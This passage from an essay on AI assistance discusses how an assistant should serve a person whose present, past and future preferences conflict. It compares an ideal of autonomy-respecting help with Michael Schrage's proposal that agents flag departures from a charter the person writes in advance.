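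They also doubt that a helper can solve the problem by adding up a person's preferences over time. Someone would have to choose weights for the past, present and future selves, and the sum would ignore the practical unity that makes them one person. They propose instead an ideal of good assistance, in which an AI assistant admits that it may not know what the person values and doesn't pretend that a hard choice has a best answer. It gives the person what they need to choose well and lets their values change without manipulating them.

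For the five schedules, this would mean describing how each would affect the person's sleep, promotion and dinners at home, and leaving the decision to them. That seems right for a yearly choice made calmly. It is less clear what the ideal requires when the person tells the assistant at six in the evening to cancel a run. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to respect the person's autonomy, but also say that underlying values can take priority over immediate requests. They leave the details of the ideal for society to work out, and the assistant still has to decide which should take priority.

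Michael Schrage, in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* (August 2026), argues that an AI agent can't avoid taking sides between a person's conflicting selves, and that by default it sides with whichever one is typing. His example is a chief financial officer who approves sixteen of an agent's seventeen recommendations after midnight to clear the queue. The agent may faithfully serve the exhausted officer while working against the priorities that the same officer set for the quarter.

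Schrage's remedy is a charter, a set of standing instructions the person writes in advance. Suppose the officer's charter tells the agent to flag any contract renewal that raises the price by more than 5%, and at eleven at night the officer orders the agent to put one through anyway. The agent records the conflict and brings it back to the officer, without obeying or refusing the order. For important decisions, it also asks what has changed in the assumptions, the aim, the constraints or the trade-offs. The person can still change their mind, but the charter makes it harder to do so without noticing. Schrage agrees with Schelling that there is no exchange rate between selves, and concludes that people have to choose which self to become rather than calculate it.

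This is a design proposal, with no formal model or experiment to test it. Schrage concedes that many people won't want a machine questioning their decisions, and would use it only for consequential ones. There are two deeper problems. First, Schrage counts a self as real only to the extent that it can bind the others, so a part that wants dinner with the children and loses every evening barely counts as real. This repeats the mistake of treating a goal's competence weight as the strength of its claim. Second, a charter gets its authority partly from being written away from temptation, and the warm boy decided about the blanket under the same condition.

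A helper could reduce the second problem by consulting the person in different states before it treats a charter as theirs. For example, it could ask about the year's schedule on a Sunday afternoon, at the end of a late evening at work, and on a morning after too little sleep, then show the person all three answers before they sign anything.
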